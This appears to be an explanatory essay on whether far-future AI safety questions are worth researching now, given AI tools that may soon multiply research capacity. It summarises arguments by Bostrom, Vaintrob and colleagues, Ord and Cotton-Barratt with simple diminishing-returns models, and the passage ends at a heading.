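# Is it worth researching far-future AI safety questions when better tools may soon make the work obsolete?

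## What is the argument for leaving far-future questions to better tools?

AI safety researchers study how to keep artificial intelligence from doing great harm. Most of their work concerns systems that companies already run or will build within a few years. A smaller part concerns the period after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. This part also covers superintelligence, AI that is far better than people at nearly all such work. Some researchers ask, for example, who should govern the resources of space once AI makes them reachable, or what people would owe to digital minds if some AI systems turned out to have a welfare of their own. Others study how to align a superintelligence, which means getting it to pursue the aims its makers or users intend.

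These questions are far-future in the sense that their answers will be useful only after AGI exists, however soon that is. If AGI arrives in 2031, somebody may want the answers in 2032.

The obsolescence argument starts from the fact that AI is itself becoming a research tool. If AI systems that greatly speed up research on far-future questions arrive before anyone needs the answers, people could use them to redo years of today's work in weeks. Today's researchers would then have done better to spend their time on something else. These systems are intermediate tools, meaning that they arrive between now and when the answers matter.

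Three dates are enough to state it:

```
today                    intermediate tools                  time of need
  |------------------------------|--------------------------------|
     people do the research          research is far cheaper
```

The time of need is the moment by which an answer must exist if it is to affect a decision. A good rule for dividing up the resources of space is worth much more before governments and companies settle the matter than after. Having the rule ten years early is no better than having it one day early, unless somebody builds on it in the meantime or needs those years to win people over to it. The argument therefore depends mostly on how long the interval is between the arrival of better tools and the time of need. If it is long, researchers will be able to do plenty of work with little effort before the decision. If the tools arrive only at the time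 of need or later, today's researchers are the only ones who can help.

### What a discovery is worth

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the core of this reasoning in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), well before such tools existed. In the last chapter, he repeats a colleague's joke that a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows that the winner could have done something important but did something else. Bostrom calls the remark harsh but thinks there is some truth in it. In *Superintelligence odds and ends V*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2014) quoted the passage at length for colleagues who he expected would be furious, and then defended it.

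The argument rests on Bostrom's definition of a discovery as an act that moves information from a later date to an earlier one. The value of a discovery is therefore the value of having the information sooner, which can be tiny even when the information itself is extremely valuable. If a mathematician proves a theorem in 2014 that others would have proved in 2017, she has given the world the theorem three years early, and the value of that depends on what people do with it in those years. If engineers can use it at once, even a small head start can be very valuable. Bostrom adds that if other theorists build on it at once, the head start matters only if their work is itself both important and urgent. When nobody needs the final result of a long line of theory soon, getting the first result early adds little.

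Bostrom weighs this against what the same first-rate mind could have produced on another problem. He applies the same reasoning to philosophy, where he expects that a superintelligence, or even moderately enhanced humans, would outdo today's thinkers on the fundamental questions. He recommends "deferred gratification", by which he means leaving some of the eternal questions to more competent successors for a while and working to raise the chance that there will be such successors. He qualifies this in a footnote, saying that he is not asking everybody to abandon pure mathematics and that it is probably very good that some people follow their curiosity wherever it goes. He is suggesting that, at the margin, some of the best minds might move to theoretical problems where a slightly earlier solution makes a difference.

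The resulting rule is to work on time-sensitive problems before timeless ones. Katja Grace, who wrote weekly notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, summarised it that way in *Superintelligence 29* (2015), with AI safety as the example of a field where early answers matter a lot. In 2014, then, AI safety counted as urgent, unlike number theory. People who make the obsolescence argument today apply Bostrom's test to questions within AI safety, and they conclude that a good part of the field can wait, as number theory can.

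Two difficulties with the definition were raised early on Häggström's blog, and both apply to far-future AI safety questions too. The first is that people seldom know when a result will be needed. A commenter, Bo, gave the example of the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a result about matrices a little over a century old on which Google's original ranking of web pages relied. Google would have lost nothing if mathematicians had found the theorem fifty years later, but would have had to do without it if they had found it two hundred years later, and nobody could have worked that out in advance. Häggström replied that the difficulty is real, but that researchers choose their problems under uncertainty in any case, and giving up on estimating the time of need doesn't help them choose. Far-future safety questions are in a somewhat better position than the theorem was. They usually begin from a decision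 that somebody will have to make, such as how to divide up space or how to treat a digital mind, so researchers know what the answer is for and roughly what has to happen before the decision, even if they can't predict the year.

Häggström raises the other difficulty with a puzzle of his own. Svante Linusson and Johan Wästlund announced a proof of Parisi's conjecture, a well-known problem, on the same day that Chandra Nair, Balaji Prabhakar and Mayank Sharma announced a different one. Häggström assumes that the two groups worked independently and that without either of them the proof would have taken another ten years. He also assumes that a second proof adds nothing, which he calls plainly false, to keep the example simple. By Bostrom's measure, each paper is then worthless because the other would have delivered the result on the same day, even though together they brought the proof forward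 by a decade.

The same thing can happen across time. If today's researchers and the AI-assisted researchers of 2032 would each independently answer some question before a decision in 2036, then each group's work is worth nothing given the other's. This does no harm as long as someone answers the question. But calling the work worthless always relies on a forecast of what other people will do, so anyone who drops a question for this reason should be fairly confident that later researchers will work on it.

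Häggström also considered whether mathematics might be valuable mainly because humans do the thinking, which would make a machine's proof a poor substitute. He found the idea arbitrary. Another of his commenters disagreed, saying that mathematicians seek understanding and that theorems are a by-product. Even if the idea is right about mathematics, it applies less to far-future AI safety questions. People want to know how to treat digital minds mainly because they may have to treat them somehow, so a correct answer from a machine would be enough if they had reason to trust it.

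### The argument in premises

In February 2026, Lizka Vaintrob and colleagues at Forethought, a small research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published the fullest version of the argument in *Which questions can't we punt?* To punt on a question is to leave it to later researchers, human or AI. The paper covers AI strategy research, which asks how AI will develop, what it will change and what people should do about it. The argument runs roughly as follows.

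1. AI strategy has more open questions than its researchers have the time or the numbers to answer now.
2. At some point AI, along with the attention of many more people, will multiply the capacity for this research many times over.
3. For many questions about the later stages of AI, this will happen before anyone has to act on the answers.
4. Research has diminishing returns: the more work others will have done on a question by the time it matters, the less one extra piece of work adds.

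Research done today may therefore lose several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of its value, unless it helps somebody before the multiplication happens or makes AI's help with research come sooner or work better.

Vaintrob and colleagues explicitly state the premises about scarce researchers and growing capacity. They imply the premise about timing by assuming that progress is fairly continuous, so that small transformations tend to come before the corresponding big ones. They also expect a world with somewhat more advanced AI to be better placed to handle many decisions about extremely advanced AI, partly because people will be closer to the problems and see them more clearly. They don't state that research has diminishing returns, but their conclusion depends on it. If a hundredth researcher-year were worth as much as the first, the number of researchers who came later would make no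 difference to today's researchers.

The argument for waiting depends on researchers being scarce. If there were unlimited researchers, they could work on everything, and at worst an early answer would prove unnecessary. Because there are few, studying how to allocate galaxies takes time away from, say, finding out which of society's checks and balances will stop functioning once AI does much of the work of government. Vaintrob and colleagues therefore recommend a "just-in-time" approach, which means working first on the questions that people must answer before AI greatly expands research capacity. For questions that belong to later stages, they would reverse the usual burden of proof and assume that a question can wait until someone gives a reason to work on it now.

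Vaintrob and colleagues argue that importance and past neglect are not enough to justify work in a later-stage area. People who choose research topics by their impact commonly look for problems that are important and neglected, because an extra person counts for more where few people are working. But under the argument's premises, what matters is how neglected a question will be when the work is needed, and a question with three people on it today may have the equivalent of thousands by then.

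The two exceptions are broader than they look. The first includes work on the early period and checking whether an issue expected late might turn up early. The second covers research on how to automate strategy research well, and perhaps also work on basic concepts, since AI may become good at answering questions within a given set of concepts before it becomes good at devising new ones. Clearer concepts from people would then make AI's work more useful for longer. Even where a question can wait, Vaintrob and colleagues would often put a little effort into a first-pass answer, partly as a hedge in case they have misjudged what can wait. They think this approach is right for a good share of the field's effort, but they also see a place for researchers who work directly on whatever will matter most in the end, or who follow their curiosity.

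The argument for waiting still applies after better tools arrive. Vaintrob and colleagues point out that waiting longer will keep yielding more and better intellectual labour, even deep into an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement. Researchers in 2032 will therefore have the same reason to leave whatever can wait until 2033. The only reasons to stop postponing are that the answer will be needed soon or would be useful in the meantime.

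### One hundred times today's capacity

As a concrete threshold for when later research could make today's work obsolete, Vaintrob and colleagues end the early period a month or two after the capacity for strategic research reaches 100 times its present level, which gives the new capacity time to produce some results. They guess that this is about five years away, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 15 years. Counted from the post's publication, that means early 2031, with a range from late summer 2027 to early 2041. The guess is rough. They call it "eyeballed", and the far end of the range is ten times as distant as the near end. It is also unclear how anyone would measure capacity for strategic research. It could mean pages of analysis or sound answers to hard questions, and the two could reach the 100-fold mark years apart.

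We need an assumption about how returns diminish to estimate how much value today's work loses when better tools multiply research capacity. A common choice is logarithmic returns, under which each doubling of the total work on a question adds the same benefit. Going from 10 researcher-years to 20 then helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. If *W* is the work already done, one more unit of work adds benefit roughly proportional to 1/*W*. An extra year therefore adds about 100 times as much benefit on a question that has had 10 researcher-years as on one that has had 1,000.

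Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who has written on how to compare causes, defends the rule as a good starting point in fields where success comes from many small contributions, with research as his main example. He thinks it works poorly in areas where people already understand the available measures well and care mostly about their direct effects. The rule seems a fair default for open-ended questions about AGI, though it will mislead wherever one insight opens up a whole subject.

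The relevant *W* is the total work done by the time it is needed, including what others do after today. In a hypothetical example, people have spent 10 researcher-years on a question and add 10 more each year, so the total after five years is 60. Better tools then arrive and immediately raise the pace 100-fold, to 1,000 researcher-years a year, where it stays. The example counts a researcher-year of AI work as equal to a human one.

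| Time from tools to time of need | Total work by then, without tools | Total work by then, with tools | An extra researcher-year today is worth less by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 61 | 143 | 2.4 |
| 1 year | 70 | 1,060 | 15 |
| 10 years | 160 | 10,060 | 63 |

The sums are crude, but they suggest that the time between the tools' arrival and the decision matters about as much as the tools' power. People know even less about how long that time will be. A single month with the tools produces more than eight years' worth of research at the old pace, yet if the decision comes then, today's work keeps over 40 per cent of its value. After a full year it keeps about a fifteenth. As long as the pace stays at 100 times the old one, the value never falls by quite a factor of 100, however long the wait. For the larger losses that Vaintrob and colleagues have in mind, capacity has to keep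 growing after it passes their marker, which it very probably would if it got that far at all.

### Where the premises fail

The argument is sound in some futures and breaks down in others, and it breaks at a different point in each.

Progress in AI might stall before the systems are much use for strategy. Premise 2 would then fail, because research capacity would not multiply and nobody could easily redo today's work later. But a stall would probably delay AGI as well, which weakens the case for hurrying. People would have decades to do the research by hand before it was needed.

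In a less comfortable future, AI could transform engineering, industry or warfare while remaining mediocre at strategy. The capacity for strategy eventually multiplies, so premise 2 holds, but premise 3 fails for every decision that must be made before then. Vaintrob and colleagues concede that nobody knows in what order the capabilities will come, and that a great deal may happen before AI can do strategic research if that ability comes relatively late. They also worry that early systems might produce large amounts of convincing slop for researchers to deal with, which would only look like a rise in capacity.

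Vaintrob and colleagues expect the early period to end before superintelligence arrives, but they explicitly exclude a hard takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence so fast that there is hardly any stage in between. In that case, the early period would last until superintelligence arrives, and there would be no meaningful intermediate tools.

A sudden takeoff weakens the case for waiting more for some questions than for others. People need to know how to align a superintelligence before they switch one on, so for that problem premise 3 fails completely, and they will have only what researchers have worked out by hand. Space governance can wait longer, because nobody will settle other star systems in the week after a takeoff. If the new system is aligned, people will have time to ask it how to govern space. If it is not, earlier work on property rights in the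 asteroid belt is unlikely to help them. So although people often raise a sudden takeoff as the general objection to waiting, it mainly supports doing work now that will be needed at or before the takeoff.

Premise 1 can fail for an individual even where it holds for the field. A philosopher of mind who would make no headway on the politics of the next five years gives up little by thinking about digital minds. Likewise, little is lost by spending a grant on far-future questions if the donor won't allow it to be spent on anything else. The work may still prove redundant, but the argument gives no reason to switch to someone who has nothing more useful to do.

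Premise 4, diminishing returns, is weakest where research has to proceed in a fixed order. If each step must wait for the one before, a hundred times as many researchers will not finish a hundred times as fast. Such research needs serial time, meaning calendar time that extra workers cannot replace. For example, one of the priorities Vaintrob and colleagues list is how entities of vastly different cognitive ability or physical size could live together in healthy ways. The answer may not matter until well into the AI era, but they think it could require new theory and a lot of serial time, so people may have to start on it now.

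As the puzzle of the two proofs showed, the argument also assumes, beyond its numbered premises, that the work will get done once tools can do it. But somebody has to apply the tools to the question, and somebody with power has to listen to the result. Vaintrob and colleagues themselves warn against assuming that everyone will be quick to defer to AI's strategic advice. A world could have ample capacity to work out how it should treat digital minds, yet use all of it for something more profitable.

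### Overpopulation on Mars

People sometimes confuse the obsolescence argument with an older, blunter case for waiting. In a 2015 interview with the journalist Alexis Madrigal, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said that in hundreds of years Mars might be crowded and polluted, with people dying there, but that working on the problem today isn't productive. Dangerous AI also seemed to him hundreds or perhaps thousands of years away, and *Superintelligence 29* quotes him as saying, "I don't know how to productively work on that."

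Ng thought that people who tried to research these questions would get nowhere, because human-level AI would need algorithms and ideas very different from those of the day. Someone who makes the obsolescence argument can accept that today's researchers would get the right answer and still advise against the work, because others will get the same answer later with a fraction of the effort.

Different evidence therefore counts against each of the two arguments. One can rebut Ng by pointing to useful work that people are already doing, as Steven Byrnes does in *"Endgame safety" for AGI* (2023). He argues that alignment has plenty of open problems that researchers can tackle now, and he cites several lists of them, including one of 200 projects on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. If he is right, the comparison with Mars mostly fails. The obsolescence argument is unaffected,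 because its proponents can accept that the projects are feasible.

The two arguments also differ over dates. Ng's requires AGI to be far off. Vaintrob and colleagues guess that a hundredfold rise in research capacity will take about five years, but this doesn't weaken their argument, which depends on the order of events and the time between them. Someone who thought in 2015 that AGI was three centuries away and now thinks it is close can no longer use Ng's reason for waiting, but may accept the one Vaintrob and colleagues give.

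One reply to Ng applies to both, however. A reader of Grace's notes observed that there would be clear signs when overpopulation on Mars became a problem, but that the point at which technical work on AI safety becomes feasible might pass unnoticed, and might come too late to act. The reader suggested that sceptics name a test in advance, such as a level of AI performance or a measure of expert opinion, for when they would agree that the time had come. The 100-fold marker could be that test for people who are waiting for better tools. But nobody regularly measures the world's capacity for strategic research, so a researcher who postponed a question until the marker was reached would need some other way to find out when that happened.

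## How far does the prospect of AI research lower the value of working now?

Researchers would have little reason to work on a question today if they knew that AI would do a hundred times as much work on it before anyone needed the answer. In a comment on *Which questions can’t we punt?* on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, the philosopher Toby Ord objects that they can't know this. He accepts the obsolescence argument when the later research is certain, but thinks realistic uncertainty weakens it a good deal. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who has written several pieces for Forethought with Vaintrob, replied to him. They agree on how to do the calculation but disagree about which numbers to use.

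### The discount

Ord imagines a question about a late stage of AI that has a 50 per cent chance of later receiving more than 100 times as much work, and a 50 per cent chance of receiving no appreciable extra work. The extra work might not come because the intelligence explosion happens inside one company that ignores the question, because AI is slow to acquire the abilities the research needs, or because people need the answer sooner than they expected. Today's work keeps its full value if the extra work doesn't come and less than 1 per cent of its value if it does, so on average it keeps about half.

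The same result follows from logarithmic returns, under which one more unit of work is worth 1 divided by the total. Let *h* be the work people have done by hand, and let *W* now stand only for the later work by AI, which arrives with probability *p*. Without the AI work the total stays at *h*, and with it the total is *h* + *W*. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives:

```
value of one more unit now  =  (1 − p)/h  +  p/(h + W)
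```

With *h* = 1 and *W* = 100, a unit of work would be worth 1 with no prospect of AI help. At *p* = 0.5, it is worth 0.5 + 0.5/101, or 0.505. At *p* = 0.9, it is worth 0.1 + 0.9/101, or 0.109, which is Ord's roughly tenfold cut.

| Chance that the AI work arrives in time | *W* = 10 | *W* = 100 | *W* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.545 | 0.505 | 0.500 |
| 90% | 0.182 | 0.109 | 0.100 |
| 99% | 0.100 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
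| 100% | 0.091 | 0.010 | 0.0001 |

The power of the tools matters much less here than when their arrival was certain. If they have a 90 per cent chance of arriving, raising the later work from 100 units to 10,000 lowers the value only from 0.109 to 0.100, because the value can never fall below 1 − *p*. A fall of two orders of magnitude, which is less than Vaintrob and colleagues have in mind, requires being about 99 per cent sure that the help will come, however good the tools are.

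The same goes for the earlier example, in which ten years with the tools made an extra researcher-year worth 63 times less. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the tools don't arrive in time, the extra year is worth only about 9 times less.

### Choosing between projects

Discounting a project's value by a factor of two or even ten doesn't settle whether a researcher should choose it, because projects differ so much in value. Ord notes that the value of a person's work varies enormously between topics, so it isn't rare for the best project in one category to be more than twice as good as the best in another. Suppose a researcher's best late-stage project would be worth 25 without the discount and her best early-stage project is worth 10. Even odds of AI help lower the late-stage project's value to 12.6, so she should still choose it. She should switch only if the chance of help exceeds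 about 61 per cent. Ord concludes that a question's timing is an important factor in choosing what to work on but shouldn't rule the question out by itself.

Ord gives no data on how widely projects vary in value, but a rough model can estimate how often the discount would change a researcher's choice. Suppose that projects follow the familiar 80/20 pattern, in which a fifth of them hold four fifths of the value, and that each researcher draws equally long lists of early and late projects at random. Before any discount, half of the researchers have their best project on the late list. That share falls to about 31 per cent with a 50 per cent chance of AI help, and to about 7 per cent with a 90 per cent chance. Ord's distinction between a factor and a filter is therefore clear at even odds but has mostly gone by 90 per cent, where he calls the effect "quite strong". At that point, the few researchers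 who should still choose late-stage work are those whose late project is about ten times better than anything else they could do.

### Dividing a field's effort

A field can divide its work among many questions, so its problem differs from a single researcher's. Suppose it has 11 researcher-years to divide between two equally important questions, one urgent and one late. People will certainly have to answer the urgent question without AI. The late question has a 90 per cent chance of receiving so much AI help that today's work on it would have no value.

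If the field spends *x* researcher-years on the urgent question, one more adds 1/*x*. If it spends *y* on the late question, one more adds (1 − *p*)/*y*. Whenever one of these is larger, the field gains by moving effort towards it, so the best split is the one at which they are equal:

```
1/x = (1 − p)/y,   so   y/x = 1 − p
```

At *p* = 0.9, the late question should get a tenth as much work as the urgent one, so of the 11 researcher-years, 10 go to the urgent question and 1 to the late one. Another year would then add the same value to either question (1/10 for the urgent one and 0.1/1 for the late one). Today's work keeps a small value when *W* is 100, but including it shifts the split only to about 9.9 and 1.1. With even odds of AI help, the late question would get half as much work as the urgent one.

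Ord thinks this comes to more than the minimal investment that Vaintrob and colleagues recommend for questions that can wait. Suppose a field has 110 people, half its questions are urgent and half are late, and the late ones have a 90 per cent chance of getting help from AI. Ten people would then work full time on late questions, which is much more work than a first-pass answer would take. The share also rises with importance. If a late question matters ten times as much as an urgent one, a 90 per cent chance of help gives the two equal claims on researchers' time. This case isn't far-fetched, since Vaintrob and colleagues accept that some of the questions they would postpone may ultimately be more important than the ones they would keep.

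The proportions apply to all the work on a question, including past work. If people have already spent 10 researcher-years on the urgent question and 5 on the late one, the next 40 should all go to the urgent one. But if they have spent 100 on the urgent question and 1 on the late one, another year on the late question is worth ten times as much as another year on the urgent one, even after the discount. Past neglect is therefore still a reason to work on the late question, but only to the extent that AI help may fail to come.

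These conclusions assume logarithmic returns, and the split depends on that assumption more than the discount does. Cotton-Barratt defends the logarithmic rule for research but expects it to break down at the very start and the very end of a field. He cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the total number of contributors and found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields but a square-root pattern in young ones. Cotton-Barratt is unsure how well such counts track progress. Still, several far-future questions, such as the welfare of digital minds, belong to young fields, where the logarithmic rule may not hold.

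Under square-root returns, a hundredfold rise in total work makes an extra unit only about ten times less valuable, so at a 90 per cent chance of AI help, today's work keeps 0.19 of its value instead of 0.109. But the best split of work becomes more lopsided, because when returns diminish slowly, a field loses little by concentrating on its best question. If overwhelming AI help would again leave today's work worth nothing, the best split is *y*/*x* = (1 − *p*)², or 1 to 100 at *p* = 0.9. Ord's claim that late questions deserve a tenth of the work is therefore much less secure than his claim that work on them keeps a tenth of its value.

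### Planning for the futures without help

Cotton-Barratt agreed with Ord's mathematics but objected to treating the prospect of AI help as a "haircut" on the value of a topic. In the formula at *p* = 0.9, 0.1 of the remaining 0.109 comes from futures in which no AI help arrives, so almost all the value of working on the question now depends on that one-in-ten chance. Cotton-Barratt thinks people who work on it now should say so and condition their plans on the absence of help, which means assuming that it won't come and asking what would then be useful.

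Which research is most useful now may depend on why AI help would fail. If one company has the best AI and ignores the question, its staff might be able to use a short set of recommendations but would have no time for a long book. If AI masters engineering but remains poor at philosophy, people will need deep conceptual work. If the decision comes early, a rough answer will be more useful than a thorough one that isn't ready. A note in *Which questions can't we punt?* similarly argues that, for issues expected to arise late, the parts worth studying now are often those that assume the issue arises early, perhaps in circumstances quite unlike the ones people usually picture.

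Ord conceded that conditioning is technically correct, though he wasn't sure how much it changes his simpler analysis. He found conditioning easy within a project, where a researcher can imagine that no advanced AI advice will arrive in time, but harder when choosing between topics.

The important quantity for that choice is leverage, the term in this debate for how much good a given effort does if a particular future comes about. Ord's calculation assumes that an hour of work achieves the same whatever the reason for the lack of AI help. If work does three times as much good in the futures without help, the 0.1 becomes 0.3, and the best split at 90 per cent changes from 10:1 to 10:3. If it does a third as much, the 0.1 becomes 0.033.

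Cotton-Barratt expects futures without timely AI help on strategy to look significantly worse than futures with it, but he points out that leverage could be either higher or lower in the worse futures, and he doesn't know which. Fewer people and machines will be working on the problem in those futures, so each contribution could matter more. But a company that ignores the question when AI could easily answer it may well ignore a human answer too.

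Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note published a month before this exchange, treats a similar problem. People often argue that work to prevent an AI takeover matters most if AGI comes soon, because few others are prepared and the danger is greater. The note estimates that, if people avoid a takeover, the future is worth 30 to 50 per cent more when AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 than when it does so by 2027. The earlier date might therefore offer more leverage only to someone who could reduce the risk by 1.5 percentage points in the 2027 case for every point in the 2035 case. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers who can start at once could do this and that funders couldn't, because money takes longer to spend well. Leverage in futures without AI help probably also depends on who is doing the work.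 A threefold multiplier would be large compared with these estimates, although they compare arrival dates and don't measure what happens when AI help fails to come.

Cotton-Barratt also suggests trying to make help more likely, which can add value without answering the far-future question itself. Under logarithmic returns, with *h* = 1 and *W* = 100, the total benefit is ln 1 = 0 if no help comes and ln 101 = 4.6 if it does, so raising the chance of help by one percentage point adds 0.046. A full extra researcher-year on the question, at *p* = 0.9, adds about 0.078, so matching it would take a rise of almost two points. But some efforts, such as making strategy tools available to outsiders, might raise the chance of help for many questions together. A one-point rise across ten such questions is worth about six researcher-years on one of them. Ord agreed strongly that such efforts could be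 important, and added that their value is easier to see for someone who treats the help as uncertain.

### Can anyone be more than 90 per cent sure?

In his opening comment, Ord said that it is hard to reach a 90 per cent chance that AI will make work on a question unnecessary. Disagreements at the high end matter far more than those in the middle. Raising the estimate from 50 to 59 per cent lowers the value of today's work by less than a fifth, while raising it from 90 to 99 per cent lowers that value more than fivefold.

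Cotton-Barratt thinks that more than 90 per cent is reasonable for some questions. If there is something like a technological singularity (a burst of extremely fast progress), people will advance on very many fronts, and some of the things they eventually want to do will be far harder than others. He doesn't assume that people do sensible things as soon as they become possible, but he considers it a safe bet that somebody will have done them by the time they have long been possible and become very easy. Similarly, he says, people before the industrial revolution might reasonably have predicted that the world would have much more capacity for thinking about space strategy before anyone went to the moon.

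The comparison depends on going to the moon being much harder than thinking through the consequences. It fits the question of how to divide up distant galaxies, because the engineering needed to reach them is so much harder than the research. It fits the treatment of digital minds less well. Such minds might be the systems that make the research easy, in which case the question of how to treat them would arise at the same time as the tools for answering it.

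Ord accepted that one could be more than 90 per cent confident of AI's help on some issues, but not on many. He named three things that could prevent AI from doing large amounts of analysis in time. People outside the leading companies might not have access to the tools. The analysis might be needed well before a decision, since others have to hear the ideas and get used to them. And AI's abilities might be uneven, with engineering taking off well before conceptual and philosophical work. If these obstacles were independent and each had only a 5 per cent chance of blocking the help, the chance of avoiding all three would be about 86 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance, each obstacle's probability would have to be about 3.5 per cent or less, and for 99 per cent, about one in 300. High confidence therefore requires each obstacle to be very unlikely, though less so if they overlap, as they could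 if a company both kept its tools to itself and moved too fast for outsiders.

As Cotton-Barratt observed, he and Ord also start from different assumptions. Cotton-Barratt's default is a future in which strategic research improves in time, and he then considers departures from it, whereas Ord doesn't give that future special status. Cotton-Barratt chose this default because current or near-term AI could already power tools for strategic understanding. He thinks these tools are obvious enough, and enough people will want them, that work on them will be under way before most of AI's radical effects arrive. He and three colleagues had published design sketches for such tools earlier in the same month as the Forethought post. A good design makes it more likely that somebody builds the tool, but it has less bearing on who will be allowed to use the most capable models or whether a decision will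 wait for the results. Cotton-Barratt wouldn't bet everything on his default, but he wants people to work out what betting on it properly would involve and then commit a chunk of the field's effort to it.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord puts an 80 per cent chance on AI transforming the world between 3 and 100 years from now, with a median of 2038. He keeps the range wide because well-informed people disagree, and a narrow forecast gives too little weight to the chance that others are right. Uncertainty about dates doesn't in itself weaken the obsolescence argument, but the same reasoning applies to whether AI will help. Suppose one sensible person puts the chance of AI help at 98 per cent and another puts it at 80. The value of work today is then 0.03 on the first estimate and 0.21 on the second. Someone who trusts them equally should take the average, 0.12, which is four times the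 lower figure. Even a minority of credible doubters can therefore keep the value of early work well above what the optimists would assign to it.

### Between no help and a hundredfold

Ord assumed that AI would provide either no appreciable help or an overwhelming amount. He noted that this assumption might be affecting his result and that he wasn't sure how best to relax it. It can affect the result in either direction.

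Suppose that AI does some work even in the tenth of futures where Ord assumes it gives no help, and that this equals three times the work people have done by hand. One more unit of work is then worth 1/4 in those futures instead of 1, and its overall value falls by about two thirds, from 0.109 to 0.034. But AI may also help less than he assumes in some of the other nine tenths. If the chances are 10 per cent for no help, 30 per cent for three times past work and 60 per cent for a hundred times, the value rises from 0.109 to 0.181.

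The first few units of later AI work take away most of the value of today's work, so the chance of getting almost none matters more than how much arrives in the best case. Using the average amount would therefore be a mistake. An equal chance of 0 or 100 units gives an average of 50, but today's work is worth 0.505 under that gamble and only about 0.02 if exactly 50 units are certain to arrive.

Ord's two cases also leave out the research that people will keep doing themselves. If two questions have each had 10 researcher-years of work and receive 10 more every year, the one that needs an answer in one year will have had 20 by its deadline, and the one that needs an answer in five years will have had 60. An extra year of work today is therefore worth three times as much on the question with the earlier deadline, even before applying the discount for AI.

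Finally, AI may help with one part of a question and not another. Suppose that AI is 99 per cent likely to take over the legal drafting needed for a charter of rights for digital minds, but only 50 per cent likely to settle in time which systems have a welfare to protect. If the two parts matter equally, a researcher who treats the charter as a single question, with an average chance of about 75 per cent, would value her work at 0.26. But her work is worth 0.02 on the drafting and 0.505 on the philosophical part, so she would do better to leave the drafting and spend her time on the philosophy.

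## What makes research worth more early, and what makes it worth more late?

Later work by AI lowers the value of research today, but timing affects its value for other reasons too. Ord describes five in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). An existential risk is a threat of human extinction or some comparably permanent catastrophe. Ord expected people to spend decades reducing such risks, and he asked which kinds of work they should do early and which late. One of the five reasons, which he calls nearsightedness, favours waiting. The other four, course setting, self-improvement, growth and serial depth, favour starting early, although most of the work they support isn't research on a particular risk.

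### Seeing a distant problem poorly

The further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is and what would help. Ord imagines a woman who believes that AI is the greatest existential risk and spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may later learn that another risk mattered more, that she had picked a minor part of the AI problem, that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway, or that she could have achieved more through regulation. Ord wouldn't blame her for failing to foresee this, but he thinks she exposed herself needlessly to bad luck, since she could have chosen better if she had waited.

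Ord finds it quite plausible that specific research is worth less than a tenth as much now as it would be later. Two of his reasons are also part of the obsolescence argument: others might do the work anyway, and people might later build tools that make it easier. Anyone who multiplies a tenth for nearsightedness by another tenth for AI help therefore counts part of the loss twice. Nearsightedness also includes the risk of studying the wrong question, or of answering the right one in a form nobody can use, and that risk would exist even if AI never helped with research.

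The estimate also dates from a time when AGI seemed further away. Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading AI researchers surveyed. With 25 to 35 years to go, he advised people to put more effort into course setting, self-improvement and growth over the next decade, and to leave more of the research on specific risks until after that. That decade is now over, and Ord's median for transformative AI in his essay *Broad Timelines* (2026) is 2038. By his own reasoning, then, specific research on AI should get a larger share of the effort than it did in 2014.

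Some far-future questions are still unclear, though. Ord points out in the same piece that nine years earlier there were no large language models, and that by 2035 different companies may lead the field with different technology. He advises people who plan for a late arrival to be less keen on approaches that depend on the details of today's world. This counts most against detailed proposals, such as a welfare charter for today's chatbots, which might be useless by 2035. A good account of what it takes for any being to have welfare would probably still apply.

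### Work that gains from an early start

Course setting means changing the direction of an effort that is already under way. Correcting a mistake early is worth more because more of the work is still to come. Ord's example is a community that trains specialists to fight one risk when it would do better to train generalists. He counts his own essay as course setting too. In a field that studies far-future questions, course setting would include finding out that a question everyone had postponed has an early deadline.

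Self-improvement covers lasting gains in ability that need little upkeep. Someone who is going to get a university degree should usually get it early in her career, because she will have more years to use it. An organisation can likewise become more efficient, or make itself less likely to collapse.

Growth means using labour to obtain more labour later. Money in the stock market might earn a few per cent a year after inflation, enough to buy twice as much labour in two or three decades. Recruiting can increase labour faster. Ord thinks that one extra hour of early movement building could very well produce a hundred hours of later work, though only until the people who are easiest to interest have joined. He warns that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or fall apart. *Broad Timelines* gives the example of Giving What We Can, which Ord and Will MacAskill founded in 2009 to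 encourage people to donate much of their income. More than 10,000 people joined over the next 17 years, and Ord reckons that together they have had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone.

In 2014 Ord thought it quite plausible that work on growth or course setting could produce ten times as much value if people did it early. For growth, the figure depends heavily on how much time is left. At 20 per cent a year, one hour becomes about 95 hours after 25 years, close to his figure of a hundred, but only 2.5 hours after five years. The new recruits also face the same competition from AI as everyone else. Someone who joins in 2031 to study space governance may add one human hour to a question on which AI is already doing thousands of hours' worth of work. Recruits are worth more if they decide what the AI should study or hold posts in which they can act on its answers.

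The value of course setting, or choosing which questions to work on, depends less on how much time is left. Researchers who learn they are working on the wrong question can switch the same year, and if their field's capacity is about to grow a hundredfold, the choice of question will guide much more work.

Ord uses "serial depth" to mean that some work must be done in sequence, as when builders must finish the ninth storey of a skyscraper before the tenth. It is a reason to begin early, because crowding many researchers into the last few years would bring diminishing returns. He was less certain about this effect than about the other four. He says nobody should save all research labour for the final year, but he didn't know how far ahead the work must start. The business examples he knew involved a couple of years at most. He also didn't know how the benefit of starting early compares with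 the harm of accidentally working on the wrong problem.

### When specific research belongs early

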